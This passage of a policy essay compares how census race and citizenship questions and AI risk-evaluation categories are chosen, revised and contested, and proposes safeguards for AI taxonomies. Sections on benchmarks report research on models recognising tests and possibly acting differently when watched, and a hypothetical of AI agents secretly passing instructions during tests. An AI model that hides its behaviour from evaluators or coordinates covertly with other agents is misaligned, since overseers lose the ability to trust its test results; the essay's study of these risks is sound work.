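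Those are respectable arguments for asking the question, but Ross had given a different one. The Bureau's experts had advised against the question because they expected fewer immigrant households to respond, and had suggested getting citizenship data from existing records. Ross had not tested the question on a census form, and the public could comment only after the announcement. The Census Project's *Census Bureau Overwhelmed By Public Comments Opposing Citizenship Question* (2019) reported that about 99% of the nearly 138,000 comments on the question opposed it.

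Internal documents disclosed in court showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his time in office, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. In June 2019 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution allowed a citizenship question and that Ross could overrule the Bureau's experts. But it blocked the question because a majority found that the Voting Rights Act explanation "seems to have been contrived". The administration gave up trying to add the question two weeks later.

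A test the Bureau ran that summer found no significant difference in overall response between forms with and without the question, although response was lower in some areas with many Hispanic people or noncitizens. So the question might have done less damage than its opponents feared. But even when a policy is good, giving a false reason for it leaves the public unable to judge what the officials were trying to achieve.

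### The proposal to drop race from the 2030 census

On 10 September 2026 the Census Bureau proposed a two-part rule. The first part would exclude noncitizens without a green card from the state totals used to divide seats in Congress. The second would bar questions on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the census form. Race has been on the form in some way since 1790.

The Bureau says the count should be "colorblind" and that "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race" should not distort it. Schneider (2026), in *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered*, reports two further reasons, that asking about race puts privacy at risk and that dropping the question would improve response rates. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that the Bureau also expects to rely more on records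 the government already holds. The fullest reply came from two associations of demographers, the Population Association of America and Association of Population Centers (2026).

| The Bureau's reason | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The census exists to share out seats, and race is irrelevant to that | Correct: the calculation needs only each state's total | It doesn't need any other personal detail either |
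| The count should be colourblind | An open statement of principle, which no test could refute | The government could still ask about race in other surveys or take it from records |
| A shorter form would get more responses | Plausible for forms in general | The form is already very short, and the Bureau may add a question on legal status |
| Asking about race endangers privacy | People are harder to identify when less is known about them | This summer the administration banned the privacy protections used in 2020, as Schneider notes |

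Colourblindness is the reason that fits best. Many Americans sincerely believe the state should not sort people by race, and a government that acts on this belief is giving lawful political direction, whatever the effect on the figures. The arguments from privacy and response rates fit badly because other parts of the administration's plan seem to undermine both. However, the older methods the administration prefers, publishing less detail or withholding figures, do protect privacy. The Bureau also presents the two parts of the rule as independent, so a contradiction between them doesn't refute either one.

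The testing was poor. The Bureau had planned a trial census at six sites in 2026. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data privacy concerns could mean less race and ethnicity data* (2026) reports that the Bureau cut this to two sites and switched to the American Community Survey form, which is far longer than a census form and asks about citizenship and race. The trial therefore can't show whether a census form without race would get more responses. The Census Project's *Final statement on 2026 Census Test* (2026) objects that the Bureau had received 336 comments on the redesign by 5 March and announced a disappointing final design on 23 March.

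In The Census Project's *Proposed & Untested Changes to 2030 Census Residence Rule* (2026), six former directors and acting directors of the Census Bureau, who served under presidents of both parties, called for full testing and published findings before any change to who counts as a resident. They also opposed the rest of the rule.

The evidence on procedure is mixed. Anand, Jarosz and Dick (2026), in *Why Seemingly Arcane Process Changes to the Decennial Census Would be Catastrophic*, object that the rule would put into regulations what the Bureau has traditionally set as policy. But making a regulation requires public notice and comment, which is a more formal process than setting policy. A regulation would also be harder for a later government to undo. The Commerce Department had departed more clearly from normal procedure earlier, when it abolished the Bureau's outside advisory committees,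 including the one for the 2030 census. The League of Women Voters (2026) reports that the department said the committees had fulfilled their purposes, which is hard to believe of the 2030 committee because that census was still five years away.

The Bureau at first gave people 33 days to comment, until 13 October, then extended the deadline to 2 November, for a total of 53 days. The SPD 15 proposals in 2023 were open for comment for three months. According to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026), people submitted nearly 150,000 comments, and most opposed the rule. Contreras cites an outside analysis of the first 52,424 published comments, in which 86% opposed the rule and 88% discussed the race questions. As with the disability proposal, these figures describe only the people who chose to comment.

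Forty-five House Republicans wrote in support. Sapp (2026), in *Rep. Miller Leads 44 Members in Letter Calling for Citizenship-Only Census Count*, emphasises the other half of the rule, the citizenship-only count. Opponents included 153 House Democrats, who wrote that the rule would erase data needed to find and fight discrimination (House Oversight Democrats, 2026), and 26 senators, of whom only Lisa Murkowski is a Republican. More than 200 advocacy groups joined comments led by the Leadership Conference. Businesses also objected. The Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) warned that the change would "hobble" the market research industry and create significant costs and risks for the many other sectors that rely on it.

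The demographers' main objection is that other surveys rely on the census count of race to correct their samples. Suppose 12% of a county's people are Black but only 8% of survey respondents there are. Statisticians who know the census figure can correct the shortfall by giving each Black respondent a weight of 1.5. Without that figure, they may not know there is a shortfall. Keeping race on the American Community Survey therefore doesn't replace asking about it in the census. Government records are a poor substitute too, because many have no entry for race and others contain a guess by a clerk or nurse.

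The Bureau has openly acknowledged some of the damage its proposed rule would do to its other statistics. Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Defend “Clear Meaning of the Constitution” From Proposed Census Change* (2026) quotes the Bureau's regulatory filing as conceding that the rule "deteriorates the accuracy" of poverty, cancer and unemployment rates, among others.

In mid-November 2026 the rule was still a proposal. The administration is supposed to send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by 1 April 2027, and NPR expects legal challenges. A new president could also reverse the plan in January 2029, though that would be very late for a census that needs years of preparation.

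### The charge that the 2024 categories were political

Many supporters of the proposal think capture happened long ago and that they are undoing it. The Heritage Foundation argues that progressive groups pressed officials to create the 1977 categories. It quotes the sociologist Cristina Mora, who found that census officials were reluctant to create a Hispanic category and that Mexican American activists helped push them into it. The foundation also urged President Trump to rescind SPD 15. In a related complaint, the law professor David Bernstein (2024) calls the official definitions somewhat arbitrary, since "Hispanic" included people from Spain but excluded Brazilians.

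The 2024 version drew the same charge. NPR quotes the Project 2025 policy agenda as reporting conservative concerns that the new data "could be skewed to bolster progressive political agendas". A May 2026 paper from the Center for Renewing America went further. It argued, as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Has the Census Become a ‘Woke’ Tool of ‘Neo-Marxist Ideologies’?*, that universities and agencies can't set racial targets, and lawyers can't defend racially drawn districts, unless the government first sorts people into categories. On this view, finer categories produce more grievances. Russell Vought, who founded the center, now directs OMB, which decides the future of SPD 15.

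Mora's research is good evidence that lobbying shaped the Hispanic category. But Congress had asked for data on Americans of Spanish origin in 1976, so the category was also a result of lawful political direction. Arbitrary boundaries don't show capture either, because any definition of a group leaves out someone who nearly fits.

The 2022–24 review showed few of the warning signs. It followed the usual procedure, drew on a very large test, allowed three months for comments and published reasons that matched its decisions. OMB also refused several popular requests. Denice Ross, then the government's chief data scientist, told Talking Points Memo that all data are political to a degree but that the political appointees took care not to interfere.

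The critics are right that decades of careful consultation could still tilt a standard towards adding categories. People who want a new category have an organisation and a reason to write in, while people who want the government to use fewer categories, or none, usually have neither. That is a reason to seek out the second group in the next review, but it doesn't show that the Middle Eastern category misdescribes anyone. Most Iranians in the 2015 test chose that category when it was available.

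Their deeper objection is to the purpose of the data. If racial data exist to enforce civil rights laws, using them for that purpose is the opposite of capture. Opponents of those laws, or of how courts have read them, can ask Congress to change the laws.

### Who has changed the AI lists, and why

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. More than 240 organisations had contributed to it over 18 months. The White House said it wanted to protect free speech and keep "social engineering agendas" out of the AI systems the government buys.

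The instruction settled the result before anyone had reopened the document, reversing the usual order. The free-speech reason fits misinformation fairly well, because a developer who sees that word on an official list of risks may suppress lawful opinions to be safe. It doesn't fit climate change, since a data centre's electricity use has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. A guide meant to help people notice risks becomes less useful when some of them are removed, even though the White House acted in public and within its powers, and organisations can still track whatever they like. If NIST applied the same instruction to its list of twelve generative AI risks, environmental impacts would be an obvious candidate for removal.

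In February 2025 the British government changed the remit of its AI testing body, the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers said it should concentrate on the most serious risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, to protect the public. They announced the change in a press release, without consultation, a few days after Britain had declined to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris. Some critics suspected an effort to please Washington.

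Timing alone is weak evidence of capture, and a small institute can reasonably specialise. Other British regulators enforce the law on discrimination and data protection. The institute also continued to study how chatbots persuade people about politics, so its work narrowed less than the announcement implied. But those regulators don't normally test the most advanced models before release, so there could be no organisation responsible for checking the models themselves for bias.

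When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe danger in April 2025, it explained that it would instead handle the problem by investigating misuse and through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying. Its revised policy tracked only dangers that met several criteria, one of which was that the harm be sudden or impossible to remedy. Slow damage to public debate is arguably neither. But OpenAI introduced those criteria in the same revision that removed the category. The criteria can explain the removal but don't independently support it, because OpenAI could have chosen criteria that persuasion met.

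This case resembles capture more closely than the British one, because the company being measured chose what to measure and had an interest in the outcome. Under the old policy, OpenAI could not release a model that still scored "high" for persuasion after safeguards, though no public evidence shows that a model was about to reach that level. OpenAI later accepted part of the category from an outside list when it signed the EU's code of practice, which names harmful manipulation as one of four compulsory risks.

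The order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI of all kinds. *What's In A Name?*, by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), explains that the order did not change the legal definition. No system moved into or out of a regulated category, so it would be a stretch to call this capture. The term could still distort survey results, because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than any human. If a government survey asked a bakery whether it used Super Intelligence, an owner who relied on a chatbot to write advertisements might well say no. Agencies should run a split-sample test to find out how many people misread the term before they put it in a questionnaire.

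Industry's influence is greatest in Europe's technical standards. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write detailed standards for high-risk AI systems, and a company that follows the finished standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. In January 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that, of the 143 members it counted on the responsible committee, 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society groups.

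The standards bodies defend this arrangement by pointing out, correctly, that experts volunteer through their national organisations and that companies know what is technically feasible. But volunteering takes months of unpaid work, which a large company can treat as a business expense and a charity for disabled people usually can't. The companies' majority doesn't prove that they vote together, since a small firm that buys AI may want stricter rules than one that sells it.

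The four signs would not reveal capture here, because an industry majority is part of the usual procedure. Outsiders would have to examine the text and ask who wrote each clause and whether the standard lets a company decide how much risk to other people is acceptable. They can't do this for the US testing criteria, which have been withheld.

### How well the safeguards work

The United Nations Statistical Commission adopted ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 1994, and the General Assembly endorsed them in 2014. Under these principles, statistical agencies should choose their methods on strictly professional grounds and explain them, and are entitled to correct people who misuse the figures. Argentina flouted the principles for years, and the UN had no power to penalise it. The censure that mattered came from the International Monetary Fund, whose members have a duty to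 supply accurate data. The principles are still useful to a statistician who needs something to cite when refusing an order. They are less helpful with categories, because they cover methods of measurement much more fully than the choice of what to measure.

American rules are stronger on paper. A 2014 OMB directive and a 2018 law require statistical agencies to produce objective figures, and a 2024 regulation requires their parent departments to let them do so. These rules didn't stop President Trump from dismissing the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report, or prevent the Census Bureau's advisory committees from being disbanded. They also can't protect SPD 15 from the White House, because OMB, which decides on the standard, is part of it. The rules probably deter junior appointees from quietly altering figures, but they offer much less protection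 against an open decision by the president or senior officials.

A fixed review date in the standard would have helped in 2018, because OMB's silence would then have been a visible breach. The 2024 version provides for a review every ten years, but officials can move dates. NPR reports that under the latest timetable, agencies have until 28 September 2029 to switch their forms. By law the Census Bureau must give Congress the final wording of the 2030 questions by April 2028, so it could leave the new categories off the census without missing the 2029 deadline. A deadline would constrain officials more if missing it had a consequence, for example if the working group's recommendations took effect unless OMB published reasons for rejecting them.

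Publishing reasons has the best record of any safeguard here. American agencies must explain their regulations and consider comments on them. The California Attorney General says this duty is meant to expose rules to diverse criticism, treat affected people fairly, and let them build a record that a court can use. The census citizenship question failed because judges could compare the stated reason for it with such a record.

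But officials can learn from that defeat. The 2026 notice gives several reasons instead of one, so a court that doubted the argument about response rates might still uphold the rule on principle. Officials can also easily meet the duty in a document that few people read. When the Census Bureau went back to the 1997 race categories for its 2027 survey, the League of Women Voters found the change in a supporting statement to OMB but not in the public notice.

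AI companies mostly have no duty to explain changes to their evaluation categories. California's SB 53 is a partial exception. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law covers only catastrophic risks, so a company could probably still drop a category like political persuasion without explaining itself. This requirement would be worth extending to every category a company has publicly promised to track. Removing a category should require at least as much evidence as adding one, since the people who relied on it may not notice it has gone.

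Funding is the last safeguard and the hardest to get right. An evaluator that depends on fees from AI companies has a reason to avoid categories they dislike, and one that depends on a government grant can lose a topic when ministers change, as the British institute did. Philanthropic funding also has critics. The Heritage Foundation stresses that the Ford Foundation created two of the groups that campaigned for Hispanic categories. A levy on all large developers, paid out by a board they don't control and fixed for five years or more, would weaken the pressure from companies and ministers. In Europe, the cheapest improvement would be to pay consumer groups and trade unions for their time on the standards committee. The Commission already gives some of them grants, but a handful of funded experts can't follow every draft that several dozen company employees produce.

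## Where the comparison with official statistics fails

The case for copying official statisticians is an argument from analogy, and it fails wherever their procedures worked for reasons that don't apply to AI. It runs as follows:

1. AI evaluation categories resemble official ones in certain respects. Someone has to draw a line, the figures depend on where it falls, people make decisions with those figures, and the people affected disagree about the line.
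2. Certain procedures served official statistics well because of those respects. Published reasons gave the losers something to check, large tests corrected guesses about how people would answer, and double coding separated real changes from changes in the rules.
3. So the bodies that set AI categories should adopt the same procedures.

Counting similarities and differences can't settle whether the comparison with official statistics works, because some of them have no bearing on the conclusion. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* makes this point with a legal example. In 1932 the House of Lords held that a ginger beer maker owed a duty of care to a customer who fell ill because of a snail in the bottle, partly because she had no chance to inspect it. Judges later extended the duty to engineers whose careless repairs made a lift fall, but refused to extend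 it to a defective crane because the injured workman had been able to examine it. A lift is no more like ginger beer than a crane is, but the crane case lacked part of the reason for the duty, which was that the injured person couldn't inspect the product.

If AI evaluation lacks something that official statistics has, the comparison fails only for the procedures that depend on it. Even a good analogy shows only that a procedure is worth trying.

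### People can say who they are

Respondents are the authority on their own race, so if a woman says she is Lebanese, the Census Bureau has no better source. But a risk category describes an AI system and its effects, so a third party always has to decide whether a case fits.

SPD 15 is unusual among official standards in relying on self-description. A person's cause of death, for example, is determined by someone else. The disease classification also lets readers tell how good the evidence was. NHS's *Codes for special purposes* lists separate codes for COVID-19 confirmed by a laboratory and COVID-19 that a doctor diagnosed without a conclusive test. A register of AI incidents could similarly distinguish cases confirmed by system logs from those known only through news reports.

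People harmed by AI still know things that engineers don't. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) came out of an open working group that drew on over 1,500 incidents and issues in AIAAIC, a public database of harms from AI and algorithms. Such records can reveal a harm that a taxonomy omits, but they are weaker evidence of what caused it.

Self-identification therefore doesn't carry over to AI, though consultation is still useful as a source of evidence. Because raters make every classification, checking whether they agree becomes more important, and death certificates are a better precedent than the census race question.

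### Developers can train for the test

Publishing a benchmark can change the models it measures, because the questions and answers may end up in their training data, whereas publishing a census question doesn't change anyone's ancestry. In February 2026, 18 months after releasing the coding test SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI called it "increasingly contaminated" and recommended another (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

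Sometimes a developer wouldn't even need the questions. The benchmark R-Judge asks a model to read records of AI agents at work and judge whether each is safe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that 52.7% of its 571 records carry the label "unsafe". The headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

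F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. That is a higher score than five of the 21 real models with valid results got. A measure that averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records would give the program 0.5, the same as random guessing.

Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that such failures are inevitable. Their "measurement trap" is a version of the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that people who know how they will be assessed work towards the measure instead of its purpose. They compare AI testing to the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them.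 They add that an AI model could learn to detect tests and change its behaviour without anyone intending it.

Their account overstates how directly this happens. They write that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way, but taking a test doesn't normally change a model's weights. The developer has to train the model on the results, or on something similar, and a regulator can make rules about that training.

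There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a collection of 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did best, so later ones may well do better.

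Whether models act on this is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats whether a model recognises a test and whether it then behaves differently as separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested, but also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

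People game official categories too. After Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, changed its payments in 1988, hospitals moved patients into the diagnosis codes whose prices had risen most. The usual remedy is to audit the records, and AI evaluators can make similar checks. MLCommons wrote 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones for its safety benchmark, and released only a tenth of the practice set to the public, according to *AILuminate* (2025). A model that did much better on the practice prompts than on the official ones would look suspicious. Evaluators can also study models in real use, much as researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

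Setters can therefore publish their categories, definitions and scoring rules, but not the questions behind an official grade. Gasser and his co-authors want every major evaluation framework to expire unless someone revalidates it. Expiry is sensible for a set of questions but risky for a category, because a developer who had learned to pass the privacy test could get rid of the privacy category as well. Evaluators should keep the category and replace the questions, running the old and new sets on the same models to link the scores.

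### AI changes within months

OMB revised SPD 15 after 20 years and then after another 27. On that schedule, a risk list written when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would get its first revision in 2042. In 2024, MLCommons expected its categories to need frequent updates (*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*).

Official statisticians can move much faster when they have to. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the new coronavirus an emergency on 30 January 2020, and its classification committee met the next day to discuss a code, according to CDC's *New ICD-10-CM code for the 2019 Novel Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020). The code existed by 20 February. WHO keeps empty codes in the classification so that hospital software can accept one as soon as WHO gives it a meaning. American officials had planned to introduce the code in October but brought the date forward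 to 1 April, a change CDC (2020) called "unprecedented".

Temporary categories also exist for less urgent matters. The American Medical Association (AMA) issues temporary codes for emerging medical procedures. The AMA's *CPT® Category III Codes* shows that these codes take effect six months after publication, and the health data company Health Catalyst says they are designed to be archived after five years.

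Users of a standard may take longer to adopt a revision than its writers take to produce one. The United States, Canada and Mexico revise their shared industry classification every five years, but the Census Bureau expects to move most of its programmes to the 2022 version only by the end of 2027, the year the next version is due. Statistics Canada (2023) considers making changes between scheduled revisions but weighs their effect on existing data before releasing any.

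The long gaps between reviews of statistical standards don't suit AI, but a fixed timetable, adequate time for comments and published reasons can all work at a faster pace if urgent categories are added provisionally. Much of the monthly change in AI is also in what models can do rather than in the kinds of harm that result. Fraud, for example, remains a usable category even though the tools for committing it improve every year.

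### Nobody can bind everyone

OMB can make every federal agency report the same minimum categories. No office has that power over the companies, institutes and governments that write AI risk lists, and newcomers often add another list. MLCommons wrote its own list because it found the existing ones unsuitable, then compared it with 17 others and found that they had similar categories.

The main argument for a universal taxonomy is that it would make models easier to compare. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, notes that researchers' differing definitions make such comparisons hard. A shared list also helps people notice what they have missed. Slattery and colleagues argue that evaluators who don't know the full range of risks may fail to assess them. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness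 and AI safety, credits the MIT repository with drawing attention to neglected subjects such as the welfare of AI systems.

Raman and colleagues began their work on risk thresholds by trying to reconcile the competing lists, but they "abandoned the search for an elusive universal taxonomy". They still thought a standard taxonomy would have immense benefits, but they had come to see the differences between lists as informative, because the same fault looks different to different people. When a chatbot invents facts, its developer may see an obstacle to sales, a user may come to rely on false answers, and a news organisation may worry about public trust.

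Local conditions also differ. *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (2024) argues that even a well-made general taxonomy needs refining for the place where people will use the system. A taxonomy that tries to include everything also becomes unwieldy. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe AIR 2024, which took 314 types of risk from government regulations and company policies, and warn that classifying anything under so many headings takes a lot of work.

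These objections apply more strongly to a universal list of detailed categories than to a short list of broad ones. The Census Bureau's *NAICS Update Process Fact Sheet* explains that the three countries behind the industry classification agree on some levels and negotiate when a proposed change would cross them. *SalamahBench* similarly tests Arabic models under MLCommons' categories. The objection about perspective is harder to answer. A developer might classify invented facts under reliability and a newspaper might classify them under misinformation, so allowing both labels would help.

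But a common list of names wouldn't make the scores comparable. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) scored models' answers to the prompts in each of five safety benchmarks with all five benchmarks' scoring methods, making 25 combinations. The models at the top and bottom of the safety rankings, among the 13 open models tested, mostly kept their places, but fine-tuned models, which had been trained further for a particular purpose, moved around a good deal.

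A single compulsory list of categories for the whole world isn't feasible for now, and a very detailed one would probably be a mistake. Minimum categories can still work within a single jurisdiction, such as the EU. Elsewhere, each body could keep its own list and publish a table matching its categories to a dozen common ones. It could also publish its prompts or scoring method, as far as it can safely do so.

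### Some tests have to stay confidential

Official statisticians publish their questions and keep people's answers confidential. AI evaluators sometimes have to keep the questions confidential too, even if the White House has withheld more than it needs to. When questions are withheld, outsiders can't comment on a test's wording or rerun the test to check the result.

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI testing effort and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, thinks the government should publish a set of evaluations alongside its classified ones. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) cites cryptography in reply to the worry that publication helps attackers. NIST publishes the algorithms that protect federal systems and chose its newest ones in an open process, which Taylor credits for people's trust in them.

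The comparison supports a more limited policy than Taylor's. An encryption algorithm can be public because its security depends on a secret key, and benchmark questions are more like the key. Taylor would begin with biodefence, child safety and tracing AI-generated material. Tracing is a reasonable start, but questions about biological weapons can be dangerous to publish, and evaluators can't lawfully publish images of child abuse.

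Because of this difference, the public can comment on the categories and the purpose of each test, but not on every question. The setter could let a few outsiders with security clearance and no stake in the result see the questions, and publish their findings on how often raters agreed and what the test missed. Statistical agencies handle confidential records in much the same way.

### Some harms have not happened yet

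A census counts people who exist, but some AI categories concern events that nobody has recorded, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help. Raters therefore have no cases to classify, and there is no old count to convert when a definition changes.

A record with no attacks is also weak evidence of safety. If such attacks happen at random at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in ten years is e^(−10*r*), which stays above 5% for any rate below about 0.3. Ten years without an attack would therefore be compatible with an average of one every three or four years. If models are improving, attacks may also be more frequent in the next decade than in the past.

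Statisticians sometimes keep a category with no cases. The tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases has a code for smallpox, which WHO declared eradicated in 1980, so that doctors can record the disease if it returns. But doctors know what smallpox looks like, and people agree much less about what losing human control of an AI system would involve.

A risk taxonomy could grade the evidence for such a category much as MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, does in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each technique as feasible if researchers have shown that it works, demonstrated if it has succeeded in an exercise against a realistic system, and realised if a real attacker has used it (MITRE's *Updates* (2025)). The grades fit attacks best because researchers can stage attacks. Nobody could safely stage a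 permanent loss of control, though researchers can test some of the steps that might lead to one.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorted benchmarks by how aware people are of each risk and how well they understand it, and found that benchmarks systematically cover some kinds of risk more than others. Directly estimating the probability of a rare disaster is not an easy substitute for benchmarks. Raman and colleagues warn that such estimates rest on debatable assumptions and may give only a very broad range.

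Conversion ratios and trials on past incidents don't work for these categories, but clear definitions, fictional test cases and published reasons still do. A report should also say "none recorded" instead of "no risk", and explain how thoroughly anyone looked.

### Twelve months with a stable core

A regulator could revise its list quickly and still track trends. In a hypothetical case, it has ten core categories, which it changes only once a year, and three empty slots for provisional ones. Large developers build the slots into their reporting systems in advance, much as hospitals have done with WHO's spare codes.

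| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | The year's list takes effect, with slots P1 to P3 empty |
| March | Two laboratories report AI agents secretly passing one another instructions during tests. Within ten days the regulator assigns P1 to "covert coordination between agents", grades it "demonstrated" and publishes its reasons |
| June | The regulator has 40 reports, but two raters often disagree (kappa 0.45) because the definition also fits agents that openly share a task. It narrows the definition and recodes the reports, of which 26 still count |
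| July | A company reports a case in ordinary use, so the grade rises to "realised". A 90-day consultation opens on making the category permanent |
| October | Raters try the revised definition on 300 stored incidents and agree much more often (kappa 0.72) |
| November | The regulator decides whether to make P1 a core category, put it under "loss of control" or drop it, and answers the main comments |
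| December | It publishes the next year's list and a record of every change |

If the regulator made no decision, P1 would lapse the following March.

A provisional label is always added to the core label rather than replacing it. Suppose companies report 150 cases of loss of control during the year, 45 of which also involve covert coordination. If the new label replaced the old one, the count for loss of control would fall to 105, an apparent improvement of 30%. If those 45 cases keep both labels, the count stays at 150.

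The record of changes should distinguish corrections from changes that affect the count. In ATT&CK, its catalogue of attackers' methods, MITRE separates major changes from minor ones, and replaced entries from those retired without a replacement (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). In April 2026, MITRE split one large category, defense evasion, into two and published files listing the differences between versions (MITRE). The hypothetical regulator's narrower definition in June would be a major change because it removed 14 of the 40 cases.

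A provisional slot could become a way to avoid consultation, especially for a minister who wants to respond to a headline. The limit of three slots and the automatic end date reduce this risk, but the regulator should also have to publish its evidence on the first day. Smaller companies could wait until a category became permanent before reporting on it.

The companies that have to report would probably struggle if the core changed more than once a year. ATLAS has moved to monthly releases (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). That suits a catalogue that security staff consult, but a company's annual figures would be hard to interpret if the categories had changed 12 times during the year.

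### Accounting and software flaws as models

Accounting standards deal better with the motives of those being measured. A company wants its accounts to look good, just as an AI developer wants a good safety result. In the United States, a private board writes the standards and a government regulator enforces them. Under a 2002 law, listed companies must pay a fee that funds the board, so they can't withdraw the money if they dislike a rule. They can still exploit a rule's wording, as the bank Lehman Brothers did in 2008 when it used a rule on short-term loans to keep about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter.

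Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed another arrangement borrowed from finance, a body like the one that American stockbrokers fund to regulate themselves. AI companies would pay for it and volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this would put the measurement inside the institutions being measured. AI companies also wouldn't have to join, whereas stockbrokers who deal with the public generally do.

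Software security is a better model than official statistics for classifying harms quickly and for covering harms that haven't happened yet. Researchers can get an identifier for a flaw before anyone has exploited it. Analysts rate the flaw's severity separately, from 0 to 10, and can revise the score without changing the identifier. But the severity score doesn't measure the chance of an attack. The method also works best for a distinct flaw that a supplier can fix, and a person's growing dependence on a chatbot can't be traced to a faulty line of code.

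AI regulators can learn more about funding and enforcement from accounting than from official statistics, and more about quickly adding categories for new dangers from software security. But accountants write mainly for investors, and vulnerability scores are for the people who maintain computers. Neither field has much practice at asking the wider public which harms deserve a category, so official statistics remain the better model for that decision.
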